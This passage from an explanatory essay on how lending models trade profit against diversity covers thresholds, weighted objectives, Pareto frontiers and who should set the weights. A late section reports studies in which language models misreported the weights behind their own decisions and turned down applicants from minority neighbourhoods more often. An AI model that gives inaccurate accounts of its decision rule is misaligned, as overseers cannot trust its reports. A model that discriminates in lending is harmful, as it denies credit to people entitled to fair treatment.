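# Explicit value tradeoffs in machine learning objectives, and who should set the weights

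## How a lending model reaches a decision and where values enter

Lenders have long used statistics to judge who will repay a loan. Many now use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. A lender usually sets up such a system to serve its own profit. It can also instruct the system to accept more defaults (loans that borrowers fail to repay) in exchange for more diversity, which here means a larger share of approved borrowers from groups or areas that have had less access to credit. May a lender do that, and if so, who decides how many extra defaults a given gain in diversity is worth? Answering either question requires knowing what the system computes and where someone has to choose.

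### From past loans to a decision

Developers build a lending model from records of old accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, described the usual procedure in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lending. The developer draws a sample that normally holds at least 1,000 "good" accounts, 1,000 "bad" ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Statistical analysis then narrows hundreds of characteristics to the few that best separate good accounts from bad, such as current debts or time with the same employer. In a traditional scorecard, each answer earns points, which add up to a score. Newer machine-learning models replace the table of points with a far more complicated function, but their inputs and outputs are much the same.

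A score only ranks people. To turn it into an estimated chance of repayment, the lender calibrates it by checking how often past borrowers with that score defaulted and adjusting for differences between those borrowers and today's applicants. If the calibration is good, about nine in ten people with an estimated 90% chance of repaying will repay.

Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants in the sample would have repaid. Lending to everyone to find out would cost too much, so banks fill the gap with assumptions, a practice known as reject inference. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, discuss two options. A modeller can assume that the pattern found among approved borrowers also applies to rejected applicants, who may be unlike any of them, or can assume that the earlier refusals were right. They doubt that the second assumption often holds.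 If loan officers once turned down creditworthy applicants from a certain neighbourhood, a model built on that assumption would learn to treat living there as a sign of risk.

Only the last step produces a yes or a no. The lender picks a threshold, the lowest estimated chance of repayment at which it will approve an applicant. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same step in terms of risk, with the lender first selecting an acceptable level and then funding the applicants who fall below it. A repayment threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% limit on the risk of default.

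Prediction and decision are therefore separate acts, and different people often perform them. A credit bureau supplies scores to many banks, and each bank sets its own cut-off. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, point out that a bank's decision also depends on factors such as the interest rate and the bank's business strategy. They conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole system, because a prediction affects people's lives only when someone acts on it. That seems right, but the modeller still bears some responsibility. If a model understates one group's chance of repaying, a lender that trusts the prediction will refuse good borrowers from that group wherever it sets the cut-off.

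### The threshold that maximises profit

Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $900. Write p for an applicant's chance of repaying. Approval brings an expected profit of 100p − 900(1 − p), and refusal brings nothing, so a lender that cares only about profit approves when

100p − 900(1 − p) ≥ 0

1,000p ≥ 900

p ≥ 0.9

The lender breaks even on ten applicants exactly at the threshold, because nine repay and bring in $900 in total, while one defaults and loses the lender $900. If each repaid loan gains G and each default loses L, the threshold probability of repayment is L / (G + L). Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) call this the break-even point in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*.

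Published examples set the threshold at different levels. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, assume a gain of $300 and a loss of $700, which gives a threshold of 0.7. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* assumes that a lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one default, which gives 0.8. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, tried losses of four and ten times the gain, which give thresholds of 0.8 and about 0.91. These thresholds all depend on illustrative ratios, none of which comes from a lender's books.

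The interest rate also affects the threshold. In a worked audit of a bank, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats interest as the whole profit and the full loan as the loss. For a loan of size s at interest rate z, expected profit is p·z·s − (1 − p)·s. The size cancels out, so the lender expects a profit whenever p is above 1 / (1 + z). The $100 profit and $900 loss above fit a $900 loan that earns about 11% and returns nothing on default. At 25% interest, the threshold falls to 0.8. A lender can therefore accept riskier applicants by charging more, though this ignores that higher interest also makes a loan harder to repay.

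The threshold is the lowest chance of repayment a lender will accept, so it differs from the default rate, which is the share of approved loans that borrowers fail to repay. If five approved applicants have repayment chances of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, their expected default rate is 5%, but the last applicant has a 9% chance of defaulting. When a lender lowers its threshold, every loan it adds is riskier than any it was already making, so the average default rate understates how much the lender can expect to lose on the new loans.

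Lenders lower their thresholds for ordinary commercial reasons. The FDIC describes the cut-off as management's balance between approvals and losses, and notes that a bank could grow by lowering it and accepting more losses. It is uncontroversial for a bank to accept extra defaults to gain customers or market share. People disagree about whether it may also do so to increase diversity, for instance by counting a loan in an under-served area as worth somewhat more than its $100, and about who should decide how much weight diversity gets.

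### Choices that come before fairness

Philosophers distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy, which concern knowledge, from non-epistemic values, such as fairness or profit. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) considers how both kinds help to justify algorithms that optimise for more than one goal. But even a lending model that optimises only for profit depends on several non-epistemic judgements.

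One choice is which outcome to predict. Banks differ in what they count as a default, or "bad" account. According to the FDIC, the label for prime borrowers usually covers accounts that are 90 days or more behind or show other signs of trouble. The data that Liu and colleagues used counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account within 18 to 24 months. Under that rule, a borrower who loses a job, misses three months of payments and then pays in full is counted the same as one who never pays anything.

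For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months doing fieldwork with a corporate data science team and observed how such definitions took shape in a project on special financing for car loans. The team repeatedly renegotiated which problem the model should solve, but seldom considered moral questions explicitly. The choice matters for fairness because the chosen outcome may be unevenly distributed across groups, or recorded less accurately for some groups than for others. In lending, for example, Mitchell and colleagues note that some repayment histories cover only formal banking, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal loans. Someone who has repaid relatives and neighbours for years can therefore appear to have no repayment history.

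A lender must also weigh the costs of two errors, approving a person who defaults and refusing a person who would have repaid. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is not a neutral measure because it counts these errors equally. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that when the two errors cost the same, the best threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result as a special case of a general formula for the threshold. With the $100 and $900 above, a lender that maximised accuracy would approve an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and expect to lose $300 on the loan. No bank would do this, so a lender that reports its model's accuracy is judging the model by a standard it would not use to make loans.

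Any threshold implies how many errors of one kind the decision-maker will accept to avoid one of the other kind. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) illustrates this with doctors deciding whether to treat patients, where counting a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm means accepting four false alarms to avoid one missed case. The lender's threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of nine to one. Among applicants just below it, the lender avoids one default for about every nine people it rejects who would have repaid.

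The calculation leaves out those nine people, because the $100 and the $900 both belong to the lender. Liu and colleagues include the effect on the borrower. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average when the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. A lender with a threshold of 0.8 refuses everyone between two thirds and 0.8, even though a loan would be expected to raise their scores. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) assigns an applicant +10 for a loan that works out, −5 for a default and −1 for missing a loan that would have worked out. With those values, a loan has positive expected value for the applicant when the chance of repayment is above one third.

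The numbers are invented, and a credit score is a limited measure of how someone's life is going, but the example shows that the borrower's break-even point can be higher or lower than the lender's. A lender that charged 100% interest would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5. Between there and two thirds, it would profit from approving loans that, in the model of Liu and colleagues, lower the borrower's score on average. The Philadelphia Fed researchers point out that default can also bring debt collectors, court action and trouble getting credit later.

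An analyst who counts applicants' losses still has to decide how to add them up. Mitchell and colleagues observe that standard evaluations treat every wrongful refusal as equally harmful, whether the loan was for a degree or a holiday home. Gupta and colleagues assess outcomes separately for the lender, the applicants, and a "social planner" who compares how different groups of applicants fare.

Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare. The Philadelphia Fed researchers compare applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else, while Liu and colleagues compare Black and white borrowers. The same set of decisions could look even on the first comparison and uneven on the second. People who belong to two disadvantaged groups may do badly even where neither group does badly as a whole. Both comparisons also leave out anyone who never applied, perhaps because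 the lender's marketing never reached them.

### Counting errors and comparing groups

Once the groups are fixed, we can calculate the usual measures just by counting people. In this example, 100 applicants come from well-served areas and 100 from under-served ones, and we assume for now that everyone's true outcome is known.

| | Well-served areas | Under-served areas |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 64 | 36 |
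| Would repay, refused | 16 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 4 | 2 |
| Would default, refused | 16 | 38 |

The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. It is 64 out of 80, or 80%, in the well-served areas and 36 out of 60, or 60%, in the under-served ones. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the lender approves. It is 4 out of 20, or 20%, in the well-served areas and 2 out of 40, or 5%, in the under-served ones. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the default rate, which divides the same defaults by the number of approved loans. The default rate is 4 out of 68 in the well-served areas and 2 out of 38 in the under-served ones, between 5% and 6% in both.

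Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Here the lender approves 68% of applicants from well-served areas and 38% of those from under-served areas. To equalize the rates, it would have to approve 30 more applicants from under-served areas, refuse some it now approves from well-served areas, or do some of both. Diversity, as used above, is the share of borrowers who come from under-served areas, which is 38 of 106, or about 36%.

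Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay (equal true positive rates). The lender could meet it by approving 48 of the 60 reliable applicants from under-served areas instead of 36. Wattenberg and colleagues present it as an answer to a weakness of demographic parity, which doesn't account for who repays. A lender could reach 68 approvals in the under-served areas by picking people at random and still satisfy demographic parity. Equal opportunity rules that out, but the lender could also meet it by leaving approvals in the under-served areas unchanged and refusing an additional 16 reliable applicants elsewhere, which would bring both rates to 60%. A policy that satisfies one measure will often break another.

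Equal opportunity also depends on knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and no lender has that information. The table lists 24 such people in under-served areas, but the Philadelphia Fed researchers had to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that reports equal true positive rates relies on a similar estimate, which is likely to be weakest for the groups to which the lender has lent least, because it has the fewest past loans to learn from.

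## How a tradeoff is written into an optimiser

A lender can make software trade profit for diversity, and the simplest way takes one extra term in the calculation. An optimiser is software that searches for the decisions that make some quantity, its objective function, as large or as small as possible. For the lender described so far, that quantity was expected profit. A lender that also wants more loans to reach under-served areas can have the software maximise

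profit + λ × (number of loans to under-served areas)

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of dollars of profit the lender will give up for one more such loan. Engineers call this kind of objective a weighted sum.

### A bonus for each loan

Call the applicants from under-served areas group B and everyone else group A, and set λ at $50. Approving an applicant from group B is now worth 100p − 900(1 − p) + 50, so the lender approves when

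1,000p ≥ 850

p ≥ 0.85

The threshold for group A stays at 0.90. The $50 is used only in the calculation, and nobody receives it. The only change in the lender's accounts will be lower profit.

Suppose the lender used to approve 300 applicants from group B, of whom 5% defaulted. With the bonus, it approves another 200, whose repayment chances are between 0.85 and 0.90 and average 0.875.

| | No bonus | $50 bonus |
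|---|---|---|
| Threshold for group B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Loans to group B | 300 | 500 |
| Expected defaults | 15 | 40 |
| Default rate | 5% | 8% |
| Expected profit from group B | $15,000 | $10,000 |

The new loans account for the whole change. Of the 200 borrowers, 175 repay and bring in $17,500, while 25 default and lose the lender $22,500. The lender loses $5,000 overall, or $25 per loan. That is half the bonus, because λ sets the largest expected loss the lender will accept on any one loan. An applicant with a 0.89 probability of repaying costs the lender $10 on average, and only an applicant at 0.85 costs the full $50.

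The last borrower approved has a 15% chance of defaulting, nearly twice the new average of 8%. If the lender earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, a bonus of λ sets the threshold at (L − λ) / (G + L). In this example, every $10 of bonus lowers the threshold by one percentage point.

The rule also works with finer measures of benefit than group membership. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give each person one score for profit and another for welfare. They show that, for any weighting of the two, the best policy selects everyone whose weighted total is at least zero. The $50 bonus is the case where the welfare score is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A lender could instead give a higher welfare score to someone who has never had a loan. Rolf and colleagues also prove that the more profit a policy has already given up,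 the less welfare it gains by giving up another dollar. In the lender's case, the first additional loans cost almost nothing, while the 200th costs $50.

### A floor in place of a bonus

The lender could leave the objective unchanged and add a constraint, a condition that must hold however much it reduces profit. It might tell the software to maximise profit while making at least 500 loans to group B. The software would then approve group B applicants from the safest to the riskiest and stop at the 500th, whose chance of repaying is 0.85, so the same 500 people would get loans.

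If the lender lowered the floor to 499, it would drop the applicant at 0.85 and save $50, the same amount as the bonus. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the improvement in the objective from loosening the constraint by one unit. It equals the bonus because a standard method for solving the problem is to maximise profit + λ × (loans to group B − 500) and search for the λ at which the floor is just met. The 500 is fixed, so subtracting it doesn't change any applicant's ranking, and the rest of the expression is the weighted sum.

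A bonus of $50, a floor of 500 loans and a 15% limit on the risk of default therefore express the same choice in different units. A board that sets the floor also accepts the $50 price, even if nobody has calculated it.

The three give different results when conditions change. Suppose that next year only 400 applicants from group B have a repayment chance of 0.85 or better. A lender with a $50 bonus makes 400 loans. A lender with a floor of 500 keeps lending, perhaps down to a repayment chance of 0.80, where each further loan costs $100. The bonus fixes the price and lets the number of loans vary, while the floor does the opposite.

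The thresholds also depend on whether the lender rewards the number of loans to group B or, as in the definition of diversity used here, group B's share of all loans. Under a rule that at least 40% of borrowers must come from group B, each loan to group B moves the lender 0.6 of a loan towards the target, and each loan to group A moves it 0.4 of a loan away. If the shadow price is $100, group B loans earn a $60 bonus and group A loans carry a $40 charge, so the thresholds become 0.84 for group B and 0.94 for group A. The lender would then turn away a group A applicant at 0.92 on whom it expected to make $20, which a bonus on the number of group B loans would never cause it to do.

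### Before, during or after training

The bonus and the floor change only the threshold, after the prediction model has been trained. Computer scientists call this method post-processing. A developer can also introduce the tradeoff earlier.

Before training, the developer can alter the data, for instance by counting each record from a small group several times. This has the same effect as giving that group's errors more weight in the objective. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group. A model that minimises average error will serve mainly that group, and the designer can correct for this by giving each group's average error equal weight. The smaller group then gets more accurate predictions. In lending, this may not lead to more loans, since a more accurate model may also predict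 a higher risk for some members of that group.

During training, the developer can add a penalty so that the learning algorithm minimises prediction errors plus λ times the gap between the groups' approval rates. The finished model may then need no information about an applicant's group, but its output is no longer a plain estimate of repayment. If the penalty raises an applicant's score from 0.86 to 0.90, anyone who uses the score to set an interest rate or to put money aside for losses will be using a wrong estimate.

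Post-processing keeps the estimate separate from the value judgement and lets the lender revise the bonus without retraining, so it seems the better default where the lender is free to use it. But it requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and the law limits what lenders may do with that knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues compared policies on a set of German credit records, separate thresholds for each group could bring the inequality between groups close to zero without a large loss to the lender, while a single threshold, which doesn't require knowing the applicant's group, could not.

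### Compromises that no weight can reach

Weighted sums have a blind spot. Suppose a lender must choose among three ready-made policies, which score as follows on profit and equity:

| Policy | Profit | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
| Social | 0 | 10 |

If these are the only options, all three policies are on the Pareto frontier, because the lender cannot switch from one to another and do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Yet no weight will select the middle policy. If profit has weight w and equity has weight 1 − w, the commercial policy scores 10w and the social policy scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. The middle policy always scores 4. As w rises past one half, the selected policy switches from social to commercial, so a slight change in the weight near that point can reverse the lender's whole policy.

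On a graph with profit on one axis and equity on the other, a choice of weights fixes the slope of a straight line. Maximising the weighted sum means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available policy. Whatever its slope, the line never touches a policy that sits in a dent between two others. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) notes that, for neural networks, weighted sums recover only the part of the frontier that lies on its convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make stretched around it. Engineers have long known about this limitation, but *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), on the design of ceramic components, still recommends the method for a rough picture of the frontier.

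A floor on equity can select the middle policy. If the lender maximises profit subject to an equity score of at least 4, only the social and middle policies qualify, and the middle policy wins with a profit of 4 against 0. Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest, can also select it. The ideal here is 10 on both goals. The middle policy falls short by 6 on each, while each extreme falls short by 10 on one, so the middle policy wins when the weights are equal. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) works through a similar case with three policies, in which the weighted sum finds two and a version of the Chebyshev method finds all three.

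The lender can do better than the middle policy by tossing a fair coin between the two extremes, which gives an expected 5 on profit and 5 on equity instead of 4 and 4. Because Rolf and colleagues allow random decisions, their frontier has no dents, and weighted sums miss nothing that matters on it. In the German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that policies with an element of chance did better than any fixed threshold when the goal was to equalise how well the groups fared.

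But 5 and 5 is an average, and a lender that tosses the coin once ends up at one extreme or the other. It gets near 5 and 5 only by tossing separately for many branches or many applicants. Two people with identical files may then get different answers, which a bank would find hard to explain to the one it refused.

Dents in the frontier make little difference to the lender with the $50 bonus. It adds borrowers one at a time, each slightly riskier than the last, so its frontier curves smoothly. Dents become a serious problem when the choice is among a few complete packages, such as three vendors' models, or when the fairness measure makes the optimiser's problem irregular.

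### Choosing before or after seeing the frontier

A lender can fix its weight in advance and accept whatever policy results, or it can have software map the frontier and then pick a point on it. Champion calls these a priori and a posteriori approaches. She separates them from the more technical choice of how to search. A "biased" search, a term she uses neutrally, steers towards one point using priorities, as a weighted sum or a constraint does. An "unbiased" search works on all the goals at once and keeps an updated list of the policies that no other policy beats.

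Champion argues that both kinds of search reliably find policies on the frontier, so a designer who wants the best available tradeoffs has to appeal to other values to choose between them. She discusses three: precision, efficiency and adaptability. Unbiased searches tend to be more precise because evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced policies. In the three-policy example, a hundred different weights would return only the two extremes. A biased search is more efficient for finding one policy, while an unbiased search is more efficient for mapping the whole frontier. An unbiased search is also more adaptable, since it can add fresh data to its existing list without starting again.

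Her main evidence is a comparison by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente on income data. The unbiased search found better policies in some parts of the frontier when the fairness goal concerned gender, but the constraint-based search did so when the goal concerned race. Those problems were convex, so a search could not get stuck on a solution that was only locally best. Champion notes that on non-convex problems the two researchers could not get usable frontiers from the biased method. Her claim that the choice is open is therefore much better supported for simple models than for complicated ones. A lender that adjusts only its thresholds hardly faces the choice, because it can sort applicants by risk and read off profit and loans at every cut-off in a single pass.

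Champion thinks that a decision-maker with clear requirements has good reason to set them in advance, and that one who is unsure will learn from seeing the frontier first. The frontier may have a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one goal requires a large loss on the other. Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case for looking first. In their lending example, a policy that did as well as possible for the worse-off group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, their measure of its expected returns. Fully equalising the groups' outcomes pushed that figure below 75%. A lender that had committed itself to equality beforehand would have discovered the size of this loss only afterwards. A frontier shows how much of one goal must be given up to gain more of the other, but it does not determine whether 200 loans are worth $5,000.

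### When the weight is not what it seems

The size of a weight depends on the units of the quantities being weighted. Many researchers, including Rolf and colleagues, write the objective as (1 − α) × profit + α × welfare, with α between 0 and 1. If the lender measures profit in dollars and welfare in loans to group B, the $50 bonus corresponds to an α of about 0.98. If it measures profit in thousands of dollars, the same bonus corresponds to an α of about 0.05. One board could therefore be told that equity has 98% of the weight and another that it has 5%, even though both lending policies approve the same people.

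Putting a weight on a rate causes similar trouble. Suppose 2,000 people from group B apply, and the lender values each percentage point on their approval rate at $1,000. A point is 20 loans, so the weight is worth $50 a loan, as before. If twice as many people apply the next year, the same weight is worth only $25 a loan. Stating a weight as an exchange rate, in dollars per additional loan of a given kind, is safer.

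The software may also optimise something other than the goal its designers had in mind. Many training methods make tiny adjustments to a model and follow the direction of improvement. Because each applicant is either approved or rejected, a tiny adjustment usually changes nobody's decision, so the method has no direction to follow. Designers therefore substitute a smooth quantity that tends to move with the real one. In one method that Champion discusses, the substitute for the gap in approval rates depends on how far, on average, each group's applicants are from the cut-off.

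A model can satisfy the substitute perfectly and still miss the goal. For example, if four applicants from group A score +1, +1, +1 and −3 relative to the cut-off, and four from group B score +3, −1, −1 and −1, both groups average zero, so a measure based on average distance shows no difference between them. Yet the lender approves three people from group A and one from group B. Anyone who trains a model this way needs to check the actual approval rates afterwards.

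Estimation error is harder to check for. The lender in the example had never lent to anyone in group B below 0.90, so its figures for the 200 new borrowers are extrapolations. Suppose each of them is five percentage points less likely to repay than the model estimates. Then 35 of them default instead of 25, and the cost rises from $5,000 to $15,000. The last borrower's true chance of repaying is 0.80, so that loan costs $100, twice the $50 price the lender chose.

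Fallah and colleagues analyse how a trained model can miss the tradeoff its designer chose, in the case of a single model that serves two groups. The designer picks a weight, which sets a target on the true frontier, but has only limited data to train the model. The resulting model always does somewhat worse than the target on the designer's own objective. More troublingly, even when this overall loss is slight, one group's prediction errors can grow while the other's shrink, so the designer has in effect applied weights that nobody chose. They prove an upper bound on the gap between model and target that holds along the whole frontier at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times the data.

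Fallah and colleagues also work out which groups to collect that data from. In general, the designer should gather more from groups that have more weight in the objective and more varied characteristics. But if the signs of default differ sharply between groups, and the lender has no other source of information about its applicants, it should collect repayment records on similar numbers of borrowers from each. Their formulas do not apply directly to a bonus on loans, because they measure fairness by the gap in prediction errors, but the lender faces the same underlying difficulty. Rolf and colleagues, whose model is closer to the lender's, prove that policies built on imperfect scores can never do better than the frontier that perfect scores would give.

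### Giving the instruction in words

Some decision systems now use large language models, so a lender could state the weight in ordinary prose. With the $50 bonus, approving someone in group B who defaults costs $850, and refusing someone in that group who would have repaid costs $150. The lender would tell the model to treat the first mistake as about 5.7 times as bad as the second for group B, and nine times as bad for group A. It is an open question whether the model's decisions would follow that instruction.

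The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used 1,248 written cases to test whether models would send patients to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a decision. Some decision prompts stated in plain words how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless visit, from 100 times worse to 100 times less bad. They then used the answers to calculate the ratio each model had in effect applied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed close to the stated ratio over most of the range, as did DeepSeek's V4 models when allowed to reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but by less than instructed. With reasoning switched off or at its minimum, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded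 to the stated ratio.

When the prompt gave no ratio, the models applied their own, which varied by model and with the amount of reasoning. The decision therefore still depends on a value judgment even if the prompt leaves out the weight.

Slightly older models did less well in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models explicit penalties for diagnostic errors and for declining to decide. The models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and a minority shifted in the wrong direction. The researchers also asked the models what weights they were using. Decisions calculated from those answers matched the actual ones in only 24% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. A lender should therefore work out what weight its system applies from the system's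 decisions, since asking the system is unreliable.

Small models that an organisation can run on its own computers have the worst record. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four such models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the records of 768 patients, using 11 cost ratios and three wordings of the instruction. The answers moved in opposite directions for the two kinds of error, and kept the right order as the ratio changed, in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Usually, a bigger number in the prompt pushed the answer the same way whichever error it described. The models' internal states held about as much information on patients' risk as conventional statistical methods extract, but the models failed to combine the risk with the costs.

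Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models of up to 12 billion parameters on 20 datasets, some of them financial. When the models had to answer without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions were inconsistent with their own probability estimates and the stated costs. Mentioning the costs also shifted the estimates themselves, by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. For a lender this may be the more serious fault, because the $50 bonus moves the threshold by only five points, and an error of that size would hide its effect. Further training on worked examples corrected much of this, although the models still struggled when the costs were presented in an unfamiliar form.

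The test closest to lending used vaguer instructions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small models judge 8,373 real mortgage applications twice with the same applicant finances, once with details of a neighbourhood where minority residents were concentrated and once with those of a mostly white one. Three of the models refused the minority-area version noticeably more often. The researchers then tried three instructions against bias, and none narrowed the gap in refusal rates in all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12 percentage points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. A general reminder to obey anti-discrimination law raised another model's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

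The prompts lacked credit scores and used a format the models had not been trained on, either of which may have distorted the results. The instructions told the models what to disregard, and none put a value on a loan. No study described here gave a language model an explicit bonus for lending to a particular group, so it is unknown how well one would follow the $50 instruction.

Without a stated weight, the balance can shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models allocate tasks, which represented job opportunities, among recipients of unequal ability. Most models favoured total output over equality. Limiting the length of their answers strengthened that tendency, while threats and temptations in the prompt weakened it. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far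 scored higher than all 20 models on a measure combining output and equality.

A lender can avoid much of this by asking the language model only for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary code. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes such a method for commercial models whose inner workings the user cannot see. It recalibrates the model's probabilities against known outcomes and makes the fairness adjustment outside the model. Most of the models in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues gave poorly calibrated probabilities but ranked patients well, so a hospital could use a sample of reviewed cases to find the threshold that best matched its chosen ratio. A lender could do the same with past loans, but only for applicants above its old threshold.

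## The case for stating the weights openly

A lender that has never chosen a value for λ still acts as if it had. If it lends purely for profit, its λ is zero. Suppose instead that its loan officers use their own judgement, and the riskiest people they approve have a 90% chance of repaying in well-served areas but a 93% chance in under-served ones. If a repaid loan gains $100 and a default loses $900, those thresholds correspond to a λ of −$30, meaning the officers treat a loan in an under-served area as worth $30 less than an identical loan elsewhere. They may not know they are doing this, and it won't appear in the lender's written policy.

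Any way of making decisions gives some weight to each goal, so consequentialists, who judge decisions by their outcomes, conclude from cases like this that decision-makers should choose the weights deliberately and let others see them. Welfare economists, who study how to compare gains and losses to different people, conclude the same.

### Weights that nobody chose

Leaving a goal out of the objective also sets its weight, to zero. Kearns and Roth, in *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a summary of their book *The Ethical Algorithm*, point out that we can be confident of little about a trained model except that it does well on the quantity it optimised. A model trained to minimise average error may therefore neglect a small group. They think most documented cases of algorithmic bias arose this way, without ill intent, and they propose being explicit about what the algorithm should achieve. In *The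 Ethical Algorithm*, a talk about the book, Kearns (2019) said that a programmer cannot simply tell a computer not to be unfair to some population. Someone has to define unfairness, decide how to measure it and say how much is too much.

The book claims more generally that there is "simply no escaping the Pareto frontier", in a passage quoted in the slides for a University of Washington course. A human or machine decision-maker that falls short of the frontier could do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Loan officers who approve someone at 0.88 on Monday and refuse someone similar at 0.92 on Friday are in this position, since swapping the two decisions would give the same number of loans and fewer expected defaults. Any other decision-maker is on the frontier and has implicitly committed to a numerical weighting of error against unfairness.

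The second half of that claim is slightly too strong. In the earlier three-policy example, no fixed weight selects the middle policy, which scores 4 on both profit and equity. A lender that chooses it must care more about whichever goal is doing worse, which a fixed weight cannot express. Choices among a few policies also reveal little about the weights. Picking the commercial policy shows only that the weight on profit is at least one half. So a decision rule limits which values the decision-maker can consistently claim to hold, even when it does not imply a precise weight. For example, a bank with the −$30 loan officers cannot consistently claim to favour under-served areas.

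### What others can do with a stated weight

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms with human judgement to argue that people should state their weights. Managers accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, and psychological research suggests that they often don't know what their reasons were. With an algorithm, an outsider can inspect the objective and the training data, then change one detail of an application and see whether the answer changes.

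They imagine an estate agency whose model ranks job applicants by predicted sales in the first year, which disadvantages women. Experts with access to the model might find that predicting sales over two years instead would remove the disadvantage with little effect on the firm's total sales. Nobody could run that comparison on managers who form an overall impression of each candidate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe how a university could measure the tradeoff between diversity and grades. It would predict each applicant's first-year grades, rank Black and white applicants separately, and admit from the top of each list until it reached a chosen mix. It could then calculate how much that mix lowers the predicted average grade, and repeat the exercise with other mixes to show the whole tradeoff. They make clear that the algorithm cannot determine whether the drop is worth accepting.

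Stating a weight can also help people see what they disagree about. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, separate three sources of reasonable disagreement: how good an outcome is, how likely an action is to produce it, and how much the distant future counts. Two directors who disagree about the $50 bonus may value a first loan differently, or they may expect different default rates. If they argue only about whether the policy is "fair", they may never find out which it is. Repayment records can settle a disagreement about default rates, but not one about the value of a first loan.

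But a lender can write λ into its code and show it to nobody. Kleinberg and colleagues say their case holds only if rules require firms to store their algorithms and training data and allow them to be examined. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### From total benefit to the worst-off

Economists often weigh different people's interests using a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's benefits into one score. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the policymaker such a function and the algorithm's designer a separate, private objective, which for a lender would usually be profit.

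Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, survey many of these functions. The best known is a family called alpha fairness, in which a person with benefit u contributes

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

and the score is the sum of these contributions. The parameter α sets how much priority goes to people who have less. At α = 0, the score is the total benefit, as classical utilitarians propose. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the logarithm of u takes its place. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters, a principle known as maximin and associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

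Suppose a lender has two groups of equal size and must choose between two policies, one with a larger total benefit and one with a smaller gap between the groups.

| | Larger total | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to group A | 81 | 64 |
| Benefit to group B | 25 | 36 |
| Score at α = 0 (total) | 106 | 100 |
| Score at α = 0.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Score at α = 1 (logarithms) | 7.61 | 7.74 |
| Benefit to the worse-off group (maximin) | 25 | 36 |

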